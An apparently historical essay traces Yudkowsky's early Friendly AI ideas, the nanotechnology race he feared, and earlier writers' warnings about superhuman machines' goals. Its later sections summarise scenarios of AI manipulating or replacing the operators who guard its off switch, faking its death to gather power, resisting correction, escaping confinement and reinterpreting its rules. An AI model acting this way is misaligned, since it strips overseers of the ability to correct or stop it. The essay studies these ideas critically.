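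*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *That Tiny Note of Discord* attribute the formal argument to "Eliezer1997". The earliest dated version found so far is from December 1998, so the label is probably about a year too early, unless Yudkowsky had an unpublished draft. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies the flaw as the unjustified assumption that what is right must be an argument that compels every possible mind. This is a fair criticism of step 5, but it doesn't address the possibility that step 2 omits, which is that things matter only to those who care about them.

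Yudkowsky described his discovery of the Singularity less dramatically in 2008 than in 1998. In 1998 he wrote that his world was altered, and he looked forward to a day when someone would say "I am become Singularity, Breaker of Dreams." In 2008 he denied that the discovery had been a thunderbolt and said it was just "massively obvious in retrospect". In both accounts, he knew at once what he would do with his life.

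Yudkowsky remembered his change of mind accurately and judged himself rather harshly. He recalled that in 2001 he had still not admitted any important error, and had treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. The *Principles* supports this almost exactly. He also recalled being unsure as late as 2002 that the old plan would have failed, which agrees with what he wrote in June of that year.

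*My Childhood Death Spiral* discusses the objection that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. Bostrom made a subtler objection in 1998. He granted that a superintelligence would probably know right from wrong, but asked why it would care. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example answers only the cruder objection.

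## Drexler, the Foresight Institute and the race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's moral argument gave him a reason to build a superintelligence, but he was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. In a message quoted in *Is rushing Friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he wrote that from an altruistic point of view he didn't care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years, and that his reason for rushing had "nothing whatsoever to do with the meaning of life". He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and no self-improving AI until about 2020. The idea that nanotechnology could destroy the world goes back to K. Eric Drexler.

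### The argument of *Engines of Creation*

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler argued that programmable molecular machines already exist in cells, where ribosomes build proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. He expected engineers to start with proteins and go on to build "assemblers", machines with tiny arms that could put together almost any structure the laws of chemistry allow, including other assemblers.

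Most of the benefits and dangers come from this copying. Artificial bacteria tougher than real ones could blow about like pollen and, Drexler warned, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed nanotechnology called this the gray goo problem, and a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause it. Drexler also worried about deliberate use. A government with assemblers could produce enormous numbers of weapons at almost no cost, and with AI's help it could seize and govern territory that a bomb would only destroy.

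Drexler proposed different precautions against accidents and attacks. To prevent accidents, researchers would work in sealed laboratories, and the public would get "limited assemblers" that could make only certain things. *Unbounding the Future*, a later book on Foresight's website, develops this idea by distinguishing experimental devices from approved products. Once a design had passed inspection, it could become cheap and plentiful, so nobody would need to break the safety rules to get it.

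Drexler proposed defending against attacks with "active shields", nanomachines spread through the environment that would hunt for dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt for germs. The Extropians knew the term but not always the idea behind it. When a newcomer asked about it in August 1999, Robert Bradbury, who said he hadn't read the book in a while, answered by describing a soft fabric that becomes as strong as steel when something sharp hits it.

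Drexler distinguished AI that can do engineering from AI that can deal with people, and thought the first kind would be enough to transform technology. An engineering AI running on computers built by assemblers might work a million times faster than human engineers. It could design both shields and weapons at that speed, and whoever had it first might gain a lead that nobody else could close. Drexler described AI and nanotechnology as speeding each other up, while Yudkowsky later treated them as competitors in a race.

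### Foresight's guidelines and Freitas's arithmetic

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In February 1999 the institute and a sister organisation held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for developers. Attendees included Drexler, Peterson, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines were voluntary, and *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) still described them as a draft seven years after the workshop. In its press release about the guidelines, the institute said that the full development of nanotechnology was "still decades away", which left time to discuss what else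 was needed.

Robert Freitas made the first quantitative study of gray goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), where "ecophagy" means eating the environment. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to live on natural material would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to copy itself. About 109 doublings would turn one such machine into a mass equal to all the carbon in living things. If nothing slowed the copying, that would take three hours.

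Freitas then worked out what would get in the way:

- **Distance.** Machines drifting at the speed of the wind, about 10 metres a second, need some 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth.
- **Materials.** Rocks contain too little energy to power the machines, and a shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.
- **Heat.** Taking apart molecules releases energy. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C, roughly what climatologists would notice at once, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

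Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined, and that machines able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident. An attacker, however, could release them in many places at once. The time they need to spread falls with the square root of the number of release points, so about four million points would cut it from 23 days to a quarter of an hour. The machines' heat would still reveal the attack, but a warning is useful only if somebody has already built the defences. Freitas's results are therefore much more reassuring about laboratory accidents than about war.

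### How the deadline took over

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he had been living with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, in 1990 or 1991. For some years he expressed no fear of it. In his November 1996 letter to the nanotechnology enthusiast in *Fortune*, he called intelligence enhancement "far more powerful" and expected the era of merely human minds to end before nanotechnology became familiar.

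By January 1999 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. *Major Technologies* named a seed AI as humanity's best hope and gave the "most probable kill" as grey goo or a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. He wanted strict security at Zyvex, a Texas company trying to build assemblers. He thought its researchers should work in threes and take the best available truth tests, and that the equipment should ideally be on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. Seven months later he was counting on lax security. When Eugene Leitl said that reaching the Singularity meant crossing a "sea of turmoil", Yudkowsky replied that with some seed AI code and a Zyvex lab carelessly connected to the Internet, everything would be over before anyone had time to panic.

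In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had published in 1995, and moved the halfway point to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investment. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He thought money and programmers could make up AI's ten-year lag, but uploading was thirty years behind and harder to speed up, so he gave up on it as a way to win the race. He set the target for AI at 2010, and preferably 2005, and thought he needed about $100,000 to get started.

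Most of this urgency was Yudkowsky's own. Drexler's date was five years later than his, and Foresight was telling the press that people had decades. Yudkowsky had close ties to Foresight by then. He announced the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* on its website in 2000 and spoke of revising it before the Foresight conference. He also signed himself a Senior Associate, a title Foresight gave to regular donors, so it shows that he supported the institute but not that he had a say in its views.

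In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky considered "nanowar" far more likely and far more deadly than a grey goo accident, which was the popular fear. Freitas's paper, which came out later in 2000, would therefore hardly have affected his argument. He expected powerful organisations to rush to develop the weapons, keep them from everyone else and use them at once for blackmail or attack. He cited two papers on nanotechnology and international security and a discussion on the Extropians list as the arguments that had convinced him. He may therefore have taken the general idea of the danger from Drexler and this particular version of it from other people.

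Yudkowsky admitted that he found the details hard to imagine. He could find no account of what stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. These are large gaps in an argument that set the timetable for everything else.

The *Plan* also covered what to do if nanotechnology arrived first. It suggested that humanity might survive in space stations, though probably not the people then alive. Yudkowsky's favourite fallback was to design a crude seed AI in advance and run it on the first nanocomputers, where brute force might make up for its stupidity. He reasoned that Deep Blue was roughly a billionth as smart as Kasparov, because it had needed to consider two billion moves a second to beat him, while Kasparov considered about two. If a nuclear war came first, he proposed leaving a record of AI research for the survivors, perhaps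 in Australia.

### Does the AI-first argument work?

CFAI also gives a shorter argument for developing AI first, which doesn't depend on a date. Yudkowsky thought AI was safer than nanotechnology in itself, but said what mattered was how much success with one technology would reduce the danger from the other. A Friendly AI could work on defences against nanotechnology and refuse to work on weapons, and a powerful enough one could remove the danger altogether. Safe nanotechnology would increase the danger from AI, because the cheap computing power it provided would make an AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly.

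Yudkowsky is right about the asymmetry, and the last step is the best part of his argument. But he compares one success with another, and a decision also depends on how likely each success is. Suppose that an AI built first has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise prevents any nanotechnology disaster. Humanity's chance of survival is then 50 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first instead, and has a 30 per cent chance of destroying humanity before anybody builds an equally dangerous AI, the chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent, so AI should come first.

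In this example, waiting becomes the better choice if the extra time cuts the risk from AI from 50 per cent to below about 29 per cent. If the risk from nanotechnology is only 5 per cent, the AI risk only has to fall below about 47 per cent, which a few years of extra research might well achieve. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous nanotechnology is during the wait, and on how much hurrying adds to the danger of AI.

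In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky accepted the added danger of hurrying. He wrote that he didn't think "we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity humanity got. In CFAI he was extremely picky about it, but he kept the order of events and argued that care would take little time. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project shouldn't fall far behind a careless one. He also claimed that delay wouldn't make Friendliness any easier, because the problem required understanding rather than computing power. But understanding takes time too, and elsewhere in CFAI he expected to improve his theory "with time and experience".

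The danger from nanotechnology was much less immediate than Yudkowsky thought. No one had built an assembler by 2005, 2010 or 2015. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later found no consensus that building things atom by atom on this scale was feasible. Drexler played down the risk of accidents. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix had published a paper explaining how to manufacture on a large scale safely. Foresight also began to discourage the idea of self-replicating machines. In *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a Foresight insider recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil suspected political motives and thought defenders would still need such machines against malicious ones. This doesn't rule out a war, but it weakens the case for a race that had to be over by 2010.

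Yudkowsky also thought nanotechnology could follow AI very quickly. In CFAI he wrote that the ability to solve the protein folding problem would be enough to get nanotechnology, as fast as commercial laboratories could make DNA to order and produce proteins from it. In *The next 100 months*, a scenario from a transhumanist mailing list in late 1999, a seed AI breaks through at 9 a.m. on 8 January 2008 and takes over a basement nanotechnology lab at 10 a.m. If events moved that fast, AI wouldn't give humanity time to prepare for nanotechnology, and the outcome would depend on the AI's goals.

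The claim about proteins has now been partly tested. Since 2020, AI programs have predicted the shapes of most known proteins with good accuracy, and others have designed new ones, but no one has built an assembler. Protein folding was evidently not the only obstacle, though a superhuman mind might manage the remaining steps. Drexler had already written in 1986 that engineers didn't need to predict how natural proteins fold, because they could design proteins that fold predictably.

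### From active shields to the Sysop

The Sysop, an AI serving as the single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, would remove the danger altogether. Yudkowsky explained the need for one by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He thought Egan had skipped the question of why the polises were all at peace, and compared a world of independent superintelligences to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each superintelligence has a one in a hundred chance of being an aggressor, the probability of at least one aggressor is 63 per cent among a hundred of them and over 99 per cent among five hundred.

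Active shields were Drexler's answer to the same problem. Like the Sysop, they are automatic defences, always on and present everywhere, and are meant to stop attacks without anyone having to govern the people they protect. But a shield has to defeat the weapons that attackers build. Yudkowsky saw no way to tell whether attack or defence would win once technology reached its limits. He disliked both outcomes, because the shields would fail if attack won, and a tyrant could torture people behind his own shield if defence won. The Sysop avoids this because nobody can build a weapon or a torture chamber without using matter that it controls. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can do as he pleases with his own property, but gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

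The Sysop therefore needs far better judgement than a shield. A shield only has to recognise dangerous machines, whereas the Sysop has to understand consent, harm and what counts as a person. If it judges badly, nothing outside it can correct the mistake. Billy Brown had made this objection on the Extropians list in 1998, before the Sysop had a name. He didn't trust "any single being with unlimited power" and thought that a large community of near equals, who could restrain one another, had a better chance of coming through the Singularity reasonably well. Yudkowsky's answer, that an AI wouldn't share the human tendency to abuse power, addresses corruption but not error. The Foresight Institute later moved towards Brown's position, and its chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* discusses "multipolar active shields", which no single power would control.

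CFAI doesn't credit active shields as the source of the Sysop, but it cites Drexler on a related problem. *Engines of Creation* warned that people who could copy themselves quickly might use up any amount of resources. Yudkowsky suggested giving each of the six billion people alive an equal share of the Solar System, and requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person enough computing power to live on. This shows that he had Drexler's book in mind while writing about the Sysop. He probably adapted the Sysop from the active shield by giving the defence a mind and complete control, though a guardian that keeps the peace is also an old idea in science fiction.

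### Joy's proposal to give it up

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were too dangerous to develop. *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) summarises his proposal, which he called "relinquishment", as a call to refrain from all such technology, and reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium.

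CFAI's reply focuses on the word "we". Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger. As a test, he asked supporters of relinquishment to start with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He conceded that a ban might work for a technology such as cloning, which changes little as long as it stays rare, but argued that AI and nanotechnology only have to be invented once. If the United States and most other countries stopped AI research, computers would keep improving and would bring AI within reach of governments that ignored the ban, then of small groups, then of "a lone hacker in a basement".

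He also argued that the proposal appealed to people because they want to run from a threat when they hear of one, even if a slight change of course would be safer. They may prefer a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction to a definite 20 per cent risk. The first option carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent, more than four times that of the second.

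The example is correct, but Yudkowsky chose the numbers, and Joy would have disputed them. Yudkowsky also treats relinquishment as all or nothing. A ban that eventually fails may still delay the technology by ten years, and whether that is good depends on who uses the time and for what. As with regulation, Yudkowsky thought careless groups would gain the most. That is plausible for a technology that small groups can develop in secret, but less so for one that needs the most advanced chips, which only a few enormous factories can make. Most of his reply depends on the assumption that nobody could slow the progress of computers.

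Yudkowsky's alternative to a ban was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up. Unlike a ban, this does some good even if only a few people take part. But others could use the same reasoning to justify speeding up whichever technology they preferred, and Yudkowsky had no way to ensure that the people who followed his advice would choose Friendly AI over AI in general.

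### "The Drexler of transhuman AI"

Drexler was a model for Yudkowsky as well as a source. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that he aspired "to be the Drexler of transhuman AI". Drexler had described a technology in detail before anyone could build it, warned of its dangers in the same book, and founded an institute that wrote guidelines for the technology's developers. Yudkowsky did much the same within about a year. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, and in April 2001 it released the draft of CFAI together with the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. CFAI discusses Foresight's guidelines, so Yudkowsky knew of them when he published his own, ten months after theirs.

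*Wired* covered the release on 19 April 2001 in an article by Declan McCullagh, "Making HAL Your Pal". Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh the same day, and Leitl (2001) forwarded the letter to the Extropians. Yudkowsky liked the title but complained that the article contained too much about him and nothing specific about Friendly AI. Some readers were angry that the institute had no code, and he pointed out that it was asking for money to start writing some. He expected hostile reactions, but tried never to use the line "Drexler was mocked!" because crackpots were fond of it.

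The *Plan* had suggested that an endorsement from Drexler might help Yudkowsky get access to the nanotechnology laboratories. By June 2001 he had one, though for a different purpose. On the first page of CFAI, Drexler calls the subject one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in our view of the future and credits the institute with making a start on it. He praises the choice of problem but doesn't say whether he thinks the design would work. Foresight's Senior Associates also held a special session on the Singularity at their Palo Alto gathering in spring 2001, so by then ideas were moving in both directions.

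## Earlier warnings and proposals about the goals of superhuman machines

For more than half a century before Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, novelists, mathematicians and computer scientists had been describing what could go wrong with a powerful machine's goals. They rarely cited one another, and several made the same point years apart. Most of the warnings take up a few paragraphs of a lecture or the plot of a story, and the proposed remedies are usually even shorter.

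### Machines that do exactly as they are told

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His lecture *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), given in Chicago in December 1959, appeared in *Science* the following May. In it he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people didn't put into it, and that its makers must therefore always be in control. His counterexample was a learning program that played draughts. It periodically reviewed past games to work out how much weight to give each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

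Wiener thought somebody might well put a learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. In his peaceful example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a man's wish for £200 by having his son killed at work, so that the company pays the father that sum.

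In all these examples the machine achieves its goal, and the harm comes from something the goal leaves out. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

People often choose goals badly and correct them once they see the results. Wiener argued that this may not work with a fast machine, because its operators need information as well as a switch to stop it in time. He compared them to patients with ataxia, who fall over despite having sound muscles because they can't feel where their limbs are. The problem is worse if the machine learns, because its designers no longer know why it does what it does. The goal therefore has to be right from the start, but Wiener gave no method for checking that it is.

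Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves was less convincing. He thought that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that nobody can be completely both, and he imagined clever Greek slaves who ended up controlling their Roman masters. The comparison is weak because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before he was bought, while a machine has none unless its design supplies them.

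Yudkowsky had probably not read Wiener's paper by 2001, since CFAI's reference list omits it. Years later, the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarked on how much the paper overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk, which suggests that his readers didn't generally know it either.

Marvin Minsky repeated much of Wiener's warning in his 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, and also used "The Monkey's Paw". He wrote that when people let a servant choose the means, they may discover too late that it has misunderstood the ends. He extended the warning to programs that can make themselves more powerful, which he thought posed the worst risk because a small design mistake could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. He expected people to build them anyway, partly to avoid working out what they want, and therefore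 to state their goals badly. He suggested that a sensible person offered three wishes by a genie might first ask what to wish for. His only remedy was to think harder before delegating.

Minsky's afterword appeared in the 1984 edition of the novella, not in the 1987 collection that Yudkowsky had read. But Yudkowsky does use an example that a well-known AI textbook later credited to Minsky. In it, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the Solar System into computers, killing everyone. Yudkowsky attributes the example to an unnamed sceptic and calls such stories "Devil's Contract" scenarios. He may have heard it from other transhumanists without knowing where it came from.

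He replied that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it already knows that the AI has behaved badly. People have some mental machinery for making that judgement, and if an AI fully understood that machinery, its designers might not need to list every forbidden outcome. This answers Wiener better than advice to choose the goal carefully, because nobody could write down everything that a goal leaves out. But understanding a judgement is different from caring about it, as Bostrom had pointed out to Yudkowsky in 1998.

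### Good on motives and off switches

I. J. Good first addressed the subject six months before Wiener's lecture, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the IBM lecture that introduced his intelligence explosion argument. He said the explosion could lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good was right to make the outcome depend on the machines' aim, which he thought should be "serving human beings", but he didn't say what that would involve.

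I. J. Good's 1965 paper claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this passage in *Technological Singularity*. Relying on the machine for this advice works only if it is already willing to help.

Some people had suggested standing by to cut off an unwilling machine's power. By 1970 Good had explained why this might fail, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. The machine could recommend its own operators, and suggest paying them well and choosing older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Most of these steps look like ordinary management decisions, and none requires the machine to overpower anybody, because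 it can influence the people who guard the off switch.

Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", just as they do with politicians. This would be hard, because voters can judge politicians only by what they say and do, and a machine that meant to replace its operators would have reason to behave well until it had done so. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program deceives people by faking its own death and gathers power in secret.

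Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and proposed an association to discuss them. He also thought that a world in which machines without consciousness had replaced humanity would be complex and pointless, with a value of zero. He still preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, because he gave those a negative value.

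In 1982 he suggested building the machine first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics. Somebody would still have to give it the goals of answering honestly and doing no harm while it works out the answer. That might be easier than programming the whole of ethics, but a machine that only has the goal of answering a question can still do harm, as the AI does in the Riemann example.

Nothing shows that Yudkowsky had read any of these passages by 2001, except perhaps the sentence about docility in Vinge's essay.

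### Asimov's laws and other unbreakable rules

Isaac Asimov's robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Many of Asimov's stories are about how the laws fail, although people often mention them as a solution.

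In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The order is casual, so the second law has only a weak effect. The robot's makers have strengthened the third law because the robot is expensive, and dangerous gas near the pool brings that law into play. At a certain distance the two laws balance, and the robot runs in circles around the pool while the engineers' protection from the heat breaks down. Each law is reasonable, and the failure comes from how the robot weighs them against each other.

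"Little Lost Robot" (1947), which is in CFAI's reference list, concerns robots that lack the first law's clause about inaction. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as harm. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, because gravity would then cause the injury. Calvin also says that robots are superior to people and would resent taking orders from them, and that only the first law keeps them obedient.

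In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy extend Asimov's First Law of Robotics to humanity as a whole. They conclude that people would suffer without them, so they quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence. The machine Good described in 1970 acts in much the same way, but for worse reasons.

Jack Williamson described a more complete failure in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots, the humanoids, follow a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Because many human activities carry some risk, the humanoids gradually forbid them. They also operate on the brains of people who resist or are unhappy. The humanoids' inventor built them to end war. He realises his mistake but can't correct it, because he designed their central computer to be safe from human tampering. When he tries to destroy it, they stop him and operate on him too.

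The inventor in Williamson's story makes two separate mistakes. His goal, "guard men from harm", omits nearly everything else that people value, which is also the problem with Wiener's bottle factory. He also makes the goal impossible to change, so the first mistake becomes permanent. The story would have supported Yudkowsky's case against "unbreakable" rules, but neither CFAI's reading list nor its references include it.

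Yudkowsky's fiction list includes Greg Egan's *Quarantine* (1992), which he praised for dealing fairly with "Asimov-coercive" mind control in humans. In the novel, an organisation called the Ensemble rewires the narrator's brain to make him completely loyal to it. He meets other people with the same implant, who have reasoned that the Ensemble's leaders disagree and so can't all represent its true interests. They conclude that people with the implant must be the best judges of what the true Ensemble is, because only they are certain to be loyal. They can then do almost anything they like while remaining loyal, because they have reinterpreted what "the Ensemble" means.

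Yudkowsky used "Asimov Laws" to mean rules that programmers impose against an AI's real nature. This is slightly unfair to Asimov, because the laws are part of the robots' nature in most of his stories, but it fits Calvin's explanation in the one Asimov story that CFAI cites. Yudkowsky contrasted such laws with a friendliness that belongs to the AI, and compared this contrast to the one that the logician Raymond Smullyan drew between Western and Eastern moral philosophy in *The Tao Is Silent*.

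### Locking the machine up

According to Vinge, Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed. In *Technological Singularity*, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years, and three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

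Vinge also rejected built-in rules such as Asimov's laws. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machine. A writer named Cade had described the same dilemma in 1966, in a passage lukeprog quotes. A government that restricted its machine's information would get worse decisions from it, while one that didn't would in effect hand the machine control of the country.

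This is a strong argument against prohibitions, because each one rules out some useful actions. It applies less clearly to goals, because a goal of helping people doesn't slow a machine down the way a list of forbidden actions does. Vinge came close to this idea when he remarked that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon", but he didn't develop it.

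Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* shows confinement failing. In the prologue, researchers follow instructions from an ancient archive to build machines they don't understand. They keep their network isolated, but a hostile Power awakens inside it and hides its activity until it is nearly ready. Yudkowsky recommended "the first seven pages" in CFAI. He also told readers to assume that nobody can restrain an AI by force, and he ruled out any design that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He very probably took the case against confinement from Vinge.

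James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), another novel on the CFAI list, begins with an accident like Wiener's examples. Engineers on the Moon ask a computer to clear away a ridge as soon as possible. It bombards the ridge with material from a launcher and nearly kills a survey team, because nobody has told it that people would object. Scientists then install a more intelligent system on a space station, give it a drive to survive and attack it to find out whether they could still switch it off. The experiment turns into a war, which ends when the machine realises that the humans are also thinking beings.

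Testing an AI in isolation is a more practical proposal than most in this literature. But the scientists gave the machine the drive that made it fight, so the test showed little about machines without that drive. A cleverer machine might also have let them switch it off during the test and waited for a better opportunity. Yudkowsky listed the book without comment.

### A First Law for software

"The First Law of Robotics", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, was about software agents that carry out instructions on a computer network. If a user tells such an agent to get a disk below 90 per cent full, the easiest way might be to delete the user's unfinished book. The agent could do this because its planner looks for any sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and the goal doesn't include keeping the book.

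Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of instruction to an existing planner. The first, "dont-disturb", takes a statement with a blank in it, such as "*f* is a file on the disk, or *f* is on a backup tape", where *f* is the blank. Throughout the plan, the planner must keep the statement true of everything it was true of at the start. The book starts on the disk, so the statement is true of it, and deleting it without a backup would make the statement false. The planner must therefore copy the book to tape before deleting it or find another way to save space. If it can find no permitted plan, it must refuse the goal.

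The other instruction, "restore", requires the program to undo changes it made along the way, for instance by recompressing a file it had to expand to read. The program gives this the lowest priority, so it will leave changes in place if it can't otherwise achieve the goal.

Unlike the other remedies, this one was precise enough to run on a computer, but it was very limited. The planner had to know everything relevant about its surroundings, and only its own actions could change them. More importantly, the user had to state in advance what the program shouldn't disturb, and it could treat anything else as expendable. If a bottle-factory owner forgot to mention bankruptcy, the program could still bankrupt him. The instructions were also imposed from outside, so a program that could rewrite its own planner might remove them, though Weld and Etzioni had no reason to worry about that in 1994.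 CFAI's references don't include their paper, and no other evidence connects Yudkowsky with it.

### A conscience instead of rules

Nick Bostrom wrote less about goals in his papers of the period than in the Extropians' debates. In "Predictions from Philosophy?" (1997), he urged philosophers to work on large questions about the future, and "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) is mainly about when computers would be fast enough. In the debates, he proposed building moral drives into a superintelligence and wondered why anybody would build one that only made park benches. Wiener's example of the bottle factory suggests that an owner could end up with such a machine unintentionally, by asking for as much output as possible without specifying what else matters.

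J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, examined the origins of moral drives in more depth. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) warned against programming robots to treat humans as a special case. He argued that the robots would be smarter than their programmers and would eventually find a loophole, reinterpret the instructions or reprogram themselves. He expected them to get around moral theories "obviously rigged for our benefit" in the same way. He wanted to give the machines a conscience that would be as valuable to them as to us.

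His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are born with a capacity to learn a moral code, much as they are born with a capacity to learn a language.
2. A code makes people act against their own interests and common sense. Groups with good codes prosper, and other groups copy them.
3. A code that has lasted for many generations therefore takes account of long-term effects that nobody in the group understands. Hall wrote that "the codes are smarter than the people are".
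4. Machines that deal with one another will face the same conflicts between individual and common interests, so they will also need codes.
5. Left to themselves, they would evolve good codes only after many machine societies had destroyed themselves. It would be better to build in a conscience from the beginning, and machines as smart as people would see the point of keeping it.

Hall even thought people had a duty to create machines that were morally better than themselves.

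Hall's argument is weakest on how machines with such a conscience would treat humans. Step 4 explains why machines would treat other machines well. Hall believed that moral codes tend to include more and more groups, since larger groups gain from trade and security, but he added that this holds only when competition for resources isn't too great. Humans might have little to offer a superhuman machine, and they would be occupying a planet full of useful material. Hall pointed out that human codes already make allowances for children and other beings with limited abilities, but evolution gave people strong reasons to care about their children, and machines would have no such history with humans.

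He also discussed a rule that Vinge attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." According to Hall, nobody had been able to find it in Good's writings, and Vinge may deserve the credit. The rule could restrain a machine that expected to meet a more powerful one, but the most powerful machine would have no selfish reason to follow it.

Peter Voss, an AI developer, replied to Hall in an essay called "Ethics for Transhumans", which he summarised for the Foresight Institute's website in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*. Voss accused Hall of confusing description with prescription, and of never justifying "group dynamism", the goal by which Hall judged moral codes. The criticism is fair, because Hall counted military power among the signs of a successful code, and by that standard a conquering empire's code would count as successful. Voss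 also thought that people could derive morality by reason, and that Hall had neglected the role of high-level intelligence. If Voss was right, a smarter machine might be able to work out a better morality, which is close to what Yudkowsky had believed in 1998.

Yudkowsky certainly knew this exchange. CFAI's list of web pages "specifically about Friendly AI" contains only these two essays. Hall, Voss and Yudkowsky were Senior Associates of the Foresight Institute, and Hall had discussed a draft at one of its gatherings. Drexler strongly recommended the finished paper in the institute's notice of it.

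Hall and Yudkowsky agreed that special rules to protect humans would fail, but for different reasons. Hall expected machines to have interests of their own and to get rid of rules that stood in the way. Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI to have such interests unless somebody supplied them. He objected to the rules as a crude substitute for understanding what people mean by friendly behaviour.

### Which ideas were available in 2001

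| Source | Remedy | How far developed | Evidence that Yudkowsky knew it by June 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Make sure the goal is the one we want | A slogan | None found |
| Good, 1959–82 | Give machines the aim of serving people, watch their motives, or ask them to solve ethics | Slogans | None found |
| Minsky, 1984 | Understand our own wishes before delegating | A slogan | An example later credited to Minsky |
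| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Tell a planner what it must not disturb | Precise, but only for small and fully known settings | None found |
| Bostrom, 1998–99 | Build in moral drives | An outline | Yudkowsky's replies on the mailing list |
| Hall, 2000 | Build in an evolved conscience | A theory of morality without a design | CFAI's reading list |
| Voss | Derive morality by reason | An outline | CFAI's reading list |

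The main dangers had all been described in print by 2001. A machine could achieve its stated goal but ruin everything else, persuade or replace the people who could switch it off, hide its intentions, reinterpret its rules, or escape from confinement. Yudkowsky can't have been the first to see any of these dangers, though he may have thought of some independently. The fiction he read explained several of them more clearly than the essays did.

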